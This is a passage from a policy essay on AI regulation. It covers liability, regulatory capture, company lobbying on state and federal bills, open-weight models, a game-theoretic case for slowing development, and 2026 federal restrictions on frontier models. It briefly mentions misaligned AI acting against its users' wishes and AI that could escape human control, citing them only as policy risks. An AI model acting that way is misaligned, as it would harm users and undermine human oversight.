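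Insurers' exclusions do little for safety while cover is voluntary, because a developer can operate without it, but they would matter much more if the law made cover compulsory. In 2024 LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* recommended compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, strict liability for some harms and wider punitive damages for uninsurable ones. Legislators have taken up parts of this. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law, and a Rhode Island bill proposed strict liability for some injuries to people not using the AI. The European Commission, however, dropped its proposed directive on AI liability. Weil regularly advises legislators, according to Harvard College (2026), but his proposal for near-miss damages remains mostly an idea.

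### Which harms liability can cover

Liability can replace most rules set in advance when an identifiable victim suffers a loss that the company can pay for, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian or a medical AI system gives the wrong dose. It can also favor new technology, and LawAI suggests easing liability law for self-driving cars that are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

Liability works less well when harm is thinly spread or hard to trace. Nozick observed that nobody will sue over a twenty-cent injury, even if 200 million other people have suffered the same one, though he thought group lawsuits might help. Harm that is hard to trace is more difficult to address. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous, but no court would hold Meta responsible. Weil thinks this may justify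 regulating open models directly. He also sees a case for rules and government help against foreign state hackers, because a company may be unable to keep them out however large its liability.

For disasters that would bankrupt a developer, liability works only if insurance is compulsory and there are near misses that courts can recognize. With both, liability could achieve much of what regulation does. Without such near misses, the developer faces no penalty until it is too late to collect one, and insurers have no incidents to learn from.

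Nobody can be compensated after extinction, so by Nozick's reasoning, allowing a risk of extinction only on condition of compensation amounts to prohibiting it. An individualist who believes a particular project carries a serious risk of extinction can therefore support stopping it beforehand without giving up individualism. Rothbard's warning is still a good reason to define such projects narrowly and demand strong evidence of the danger, since almost any new technology frightens someone.

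## How each side approaches regulation

Courts and insurers mostly deal with harm that has already happened or that someone has agreed to cover. The political fight over AI is mainly about rules that would apply earlier, when a company trains or releases a model. The skeptics oppose nearly all such rules. Their main argument is that the biggest AI companies will shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors, which is known as regulatory capture. This argument would matter even if AI were dangerous.

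### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how sincere reformers and self-interested companies can end up supporting the same law. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had reviewed proposed regulations as a government economist in the 1970s. He found that many regulators knew more economics than he had expected, and that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. He concluded that companies often want regulation because it can protect them from competitors and new technology.

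Yandle's example is the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it shuts down their legal competitors for a day. Regulators like it too because it is easy to administer. Bootleggers can hardly campaign on their own motives, so they rely on the Baptists to make the law respectable. According to Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, by 1999 economists and legal scholars had used the theory to explain subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement NAFTA.

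Andreessen applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in his June 2023 essay. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI might destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a small cartel of AI vendors and kept out startups and open-source projects. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, "even when the Baptists are right". He gives the example of the 2008 financial crisis, after which reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". He writes that the big banks co-opted the resulting Dodd-Frank Act and are now "much, much larger".

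The banking example is weaker than it looks. The assets of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, grew by about 70 percent between the end of 2008 and the end of 2022, while the American economy grew by about 75 percent in dollar terms over roughly the same period. The big banks also lobbied against much of Dodd-Frank. Small banks have a better complaint, since very few new banks opened in the years after 2010, though low interest rates were probably part of the reason. The law may therefore have discouraged newcomers without making the biggest banks larger relative to the economy.

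A law can also work when bootleggers support it. DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it was well placed to sell substitutes. The 1987 treaty still worked. The theory counts against AI regulation only if companies will reshape the law until it protects them instead of the public. Their lobbying is the best available evidence of whether they will.

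### What AI companies have lobbied for

Andreessen had some reason for suspicion. Three weeks before his essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of ability. Licensing tends to favor large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If compliance costs $10 million, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but all of the revenue of a startup that brings in $10 million.

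But when legislators proposed strict rules, the large companies fought them. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Andreessen's firm and Y Combinator. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) also lists Anthropic as an opponent. That was true in July 2024, but after legislators adopted many of its amendments, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

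Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety information, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't require them to get permission before releasing a model. Most of the heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Rules that exempt small companies are poorly suited to creating a cartel of large ones, though legislators could lower the thresholds later.

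OpenAI had changed its position by then. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". The company also wanted the federal government to shield AI developers from state laws, as did Andreessen's firm and several of the largest technology companies. That month the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

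Supporters of pre-emption tried again at the end of the year but failed to get it through Congress, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported. In an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump then told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, however, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

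The companies continued to disagree in 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes their split over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and the draft angered many of the company's usual allies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. He argues that Anthropic's draft might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is under current law.

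Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers Anthropic's draft bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it would be better than passing nothing, because it would pre-empt so much state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a post that the draft did not include everything the company would ultimately like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

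If the critics are right about the draft, it would be a form of capture that Andreessen did not describe. A large company may gain more from a mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws than from a cartel. This fits Yandle's theory that companies use regulation to protect themselves from losses while the public believes it serves everyone. But most skeptics also want federal law to pre-empt state law, so the policy they favor could benefit the kind of company Yandle called a bootlegger.

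Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide better evidence for Andreessen's version. In July 2026 Nvidia organized a letter against restricting them, after officials had considered limits on Chinese models. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), by Mike Masnick, notes that none of the three leading American laboratories signed at first. OpenAI and Google signed within days. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026), Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, was the only major laboratory that still had not signed. A company that sells access to closed models would profit if its free competitors disappeared. It may also sincerely believe that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, and its lobbying would look the same in either case.

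The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes another letter from that month, which called for controls on the pace of AI development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it, nearly half of them from Anthropic. A limit on the most advanced models would bind the leading companies first and give the others time to catch up. This weakens the explanation a cynic could offer, that employees of leading companies want development to slow because they are ahead.

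Andreessen's prediction of a government-protected cartel does not fit the record very well. Most large laboratories have lobbied against licensing, and on most major bills they sided with startups and venture capitalists. They have put much more effort into avoiding regulation than into using it to block competitors. But his warning was reasonable in 2023, and it still applies to limits on open-weight models.

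They and their opponents have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can accept unlimited donations), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* concluded that the November midterms favored candidates who back AI regulation. The center itself supports regulation, and it is hard to tell what the results show about voters' views on AI because the ads were often about other issues. For example, Leading the Future's affiliate attacked Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, over his former employer's work on immigration enforcement.

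### The skeptics' program

Andreessen's essay ends with a plan to let large companies and startups build AI as fast as they can, without protecting the large companies or subsidizing the startups. He wants "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". He wants governments to work with companies to use AI for defense against crime, cyberattacks and disease, and the United States to beat China to "global dominance". Other skeptics also want federal law to override state laws, and they oppose any licensing of models.

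Alan Jacobs complains that Andreessen's plan welcomes government spending on technology but rejects government regulation of it. The complaint is fair if Andreessen is supposed to be a strict libertarian, because using the "full power" of governments to dominate an industry is closer to industrial policy. But his position is consistent if he wants rapid technological progress rather than a small state.

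The plan relies on regulating uses instead of models. Andreessen says every harmful use of AI he knows of is already illegal. Hacking, fraud and making bioweapons are crimes whatever tools people use, so the police can pursue criminals without inspecting software. This argument is strong for ordinary misuse, because one model may help millions of people with homework and a few with fraud, and a rule about the model affects all of them.

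The argument for regulating only uses of AI is much weaker when applied to misalignment. A law against misuse applies when someone chooses to misuse a system, but a misaligned system would act against its users' wishes. The state could punish the developer afterward or make it pay compensation, but neither would help if the harm was irreversible. Regulating only uses therefore makes sense if AI catastrophe is very unlikely, and people who think it is likely have little reason to support that approach.

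Supporters of open-weight models argue that they let small companies compete, allow outsiders to study how models work, and prevent a few firms or officials from controlling a technology that everyone needs. But anyone with a copy of a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it after release. As models get better at dangerous tasks, this trade-off depends more on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

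Asking federal law to pre-empt state AI laws is awkward for people who believe in trial and error. Fifty states with different laws would seem to provide the kind of experiment that Thierer fears a global AI authority would rule out, yet in 2024 he proposed a moratorium on new AI regulation. The usual defense is that AI companies sell the same model everywhere, so a strict California law in effect binds people in Texas who never voted for it. That is a good reason for one national standard on how developers test models, but not for cancelling state laws without replacing them.

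### From disclosure to an international halt

Worried technologists agree much less about policy than the skeptics do. Their proposals range from publishing documents to banning the technology.

| Proposal | What it would require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents | SB 53, the RAISE Act |
| Outside audits | independent experts check the company's safety work | Illinois's SB 315 |
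| Licensing | a developer needs permission to train or release a model above some threshold | Altman's proposal of 2023 |
| A power to pause | companies or governments can slow development if the danger grows | Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 |
| An international halt | countries agree to stop building more capable AI and enforce the ban | the treaty Yudkowsky wants |

Disclosure requires little of companies and gives outsiders something to criticize, but a company can comply by honestly describing a bad plan. Audits can have the same weakness. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, auditors under the Illinois law check only whether a company follows its own safety plan. A federal bill known as GAAIA would also have them judge whether the company is doing enough to prevent catastrophe. The government would license the auditors instead of the models. A skeptic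 could still object that companies might try to capture the auditors.

Licensing usually depends on a compute threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047. Officials can measure computing power before anyone knows what a model can do, and a high threshold exempts small companies. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, then in five years a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ model will need only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A fixed threshold will then miss dangerous models, but lowering it will eventually subject universities and startups to licensing. Skeptics are right that a narrow licensing system would be under constant pressure to grow.

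An international halt would require far more control. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 should be illegal without international monitoring. Andreessen's remark about black helicopters seizing chips caricatures SB 53 but describes a real consequence of their proposal fairly well. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that consequence because they think everyone will die without a halt.

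### Why some libertarians make an exception for AI

Mowshowitz distrusts regulation but still wants to regulate the few most advanced AI models. He runs a small organization that campaigns against the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American-built ships, and he wants governments to leave most ordinary uses of AI alone. Libertarians can defend regulating these models by appealing to the rights of people exposed to a danger they never accepted, as Nozick's reasoning suggests.

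They can also argue that the market gives developers the wrong incentives. Imagine two companies that can each race or slow down. Winning the whole market is worth 100 to a company, sharing it is worth 50 and a catastrophe costs 1,000. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both race, 6 percent if one does and 2 percent if neither does. After subtracting the expected cost of catastrophe, a company can expect:

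| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | −50 | 40 |
| Company slows down | −60 | 30 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and end up at −50, when they would each have had 30 by slowing down together. A rule that binds both companies can secure the joint slowdown, which each wants but can't bring about alone.

A libertarian might prefer that AI companies agree by contract to slow down, rather than have the government require it. Antitrust law may treat such an agreement between competitors as illegal collusion, so the least intrusive reform could be to permit these agreements, which would remove a restriction instead of adding one. But an agreement would not bind a company that refused to sign, or one in China, so many technologists who worry about AI catastrophe end up supporting laws and treaties.

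The argument also depends heavily on the size of the risk. If every probability in the example were a tenth as large, racing would leave each company with 40 and slowing down together would leave it with 48. The rule would be worth only 8 to each company instead of 80, and a libertarian could reasonably think the harm from giving the state control of AI would outweigh that benefit. So two people with the same distrust of government can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the danger.

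Skeptics reply that governments rarely keep their exceptional powers narrow. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. They might start by asking for safety tests and eventually decide what a model may output. This objection was hypothetical until the summer of 2026.

### Federal control of AI models in 2026

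The Trump administration had promised not to regulate AI. It changed course after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs an order creating a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most advanced models before release |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public loses access |
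| June 26 | OpenAI limits its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the government has approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 |
| August | Officials reportedly finish the framework but do not publish it |

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes most of these events, and the dates for Fable 5 come from Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* and *AISN #76*. Trump's order included a statement that it did not authorize any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the government forced a company to withdraw two models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Americans lost access as well.

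Just Security explains that the order had to call the framework voluntary because the president could not lawfully create a permit system without authority from Congress, and courts would have stopped him if he tried. Export controls gave the administration another way to exert pressure. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, one that exists in practice but not in law. The public still did not know which models it covered. Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposes Trump, but people with very different politics reached the same conclusion.

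Some of the strongest criticism came from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system involuntary licensing and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. On LessWrong, a critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* considered the order a mistake and a significant loss for the "Sacks/accelerationist wing" of the administration. David Sacks is a venture capitalist who had helped shape Trump's AI policy. The critic objected especially to secrecy about how the review would work, since most lab employees have no security clearance.

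The industry was alarmed too. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that companies had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, and that some in the industry now missed Biden-style regulation. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) includes a comment from OpenAI that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, and warns that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, notes that the limits on GPT-5.6 settled the important question of whether the government had singled Anthropic out.

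Technologists who worry about AI catastrophe also had objections. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system the "worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. The newsletter agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but suspects that officials were punishing the company, which had feuded with them for almost a year and had tried to limit the military's use of its models.

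These events support the skeptics' warning about political power better than their theory of regulatory capture. Officials acted in secret, without published standards, and against a company they disliked, much as a libertarian would have predicted. But the restrictions hit two of the largest laboratories first. No cartel of large companies had asked for them, and the Baptists had not designed them.

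The events also weaken the assumption that an industry without an AI law will be free. Because Congress had passed no statute on dangerous models, companies had no standards to meet and no special procedure for appealing. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner proposes giving the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A libertarian could prefer this to the system of June 2026 because the president's power would have written limits. The skeptic's best reply is that an administration willing to stretch export controls might also stretch a new statute.

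The administration returned to voluntary promises on September 29, when AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

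Technologists worried about AI have long wanted outside audits, yet the accord promising them came from an administration that accelerationists had helped to elect. The promise's importance depends on what happens to a company that breaks it. If nothing happens, the accord adds little to what companies could already do. If the government makes releases harder for companies that refuse, the accord will have become another unwritten licensing system, with six large firms as founding members, and would look more like the cartel Andreessen warned about than anything in SB 53 does.

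### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, accelerationists and people worried about AI catastrophe both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized just before Anthropic's initial public offering. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could "concentrate power and escape human control". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

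Verdon signed it, as did Nate Soares, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, and Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" but all recognize the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is "the greater good". Among other things, the center accuses Anthropic of dropping in February its unilateral commitments to pause, and of trying to weaken AI safety bills. Lansing quotes Anthropic's defense of its strategy, which is that powerful AI is coming regardless and that it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Many worried technologists once accepted that argument.

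The signers did not have to agree that AI catastrophe is likely. The text attributes the warning about losing control to Anthropic, so someone who thinks the warning is nonsense can still object to a company that uses it to gain influence. Verdon and Soares both have reason to oppose a company that races to build self-improving AI. Soares would object to any company that did so, because he fears that no owner would stay in control. Verdon fears one AI owner getting far ahead of everyone else, so he would mind much less if many companies did it at once.

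They also agreed that Anthropic was acting as a bootlegger, so some of the people Andreessen calls Baptists have adopted his theory. But the two sides object to "self-serving regulation" for opposite reasons. Safety advocates were angry that Anthropic's draft bill would do too little and pre-empt stronger state laws, while accelerationists fear rules that do too much and shut out open-weight models and startups. The statement proposes no law, and it is hard to see how the signers could have agreed on one.
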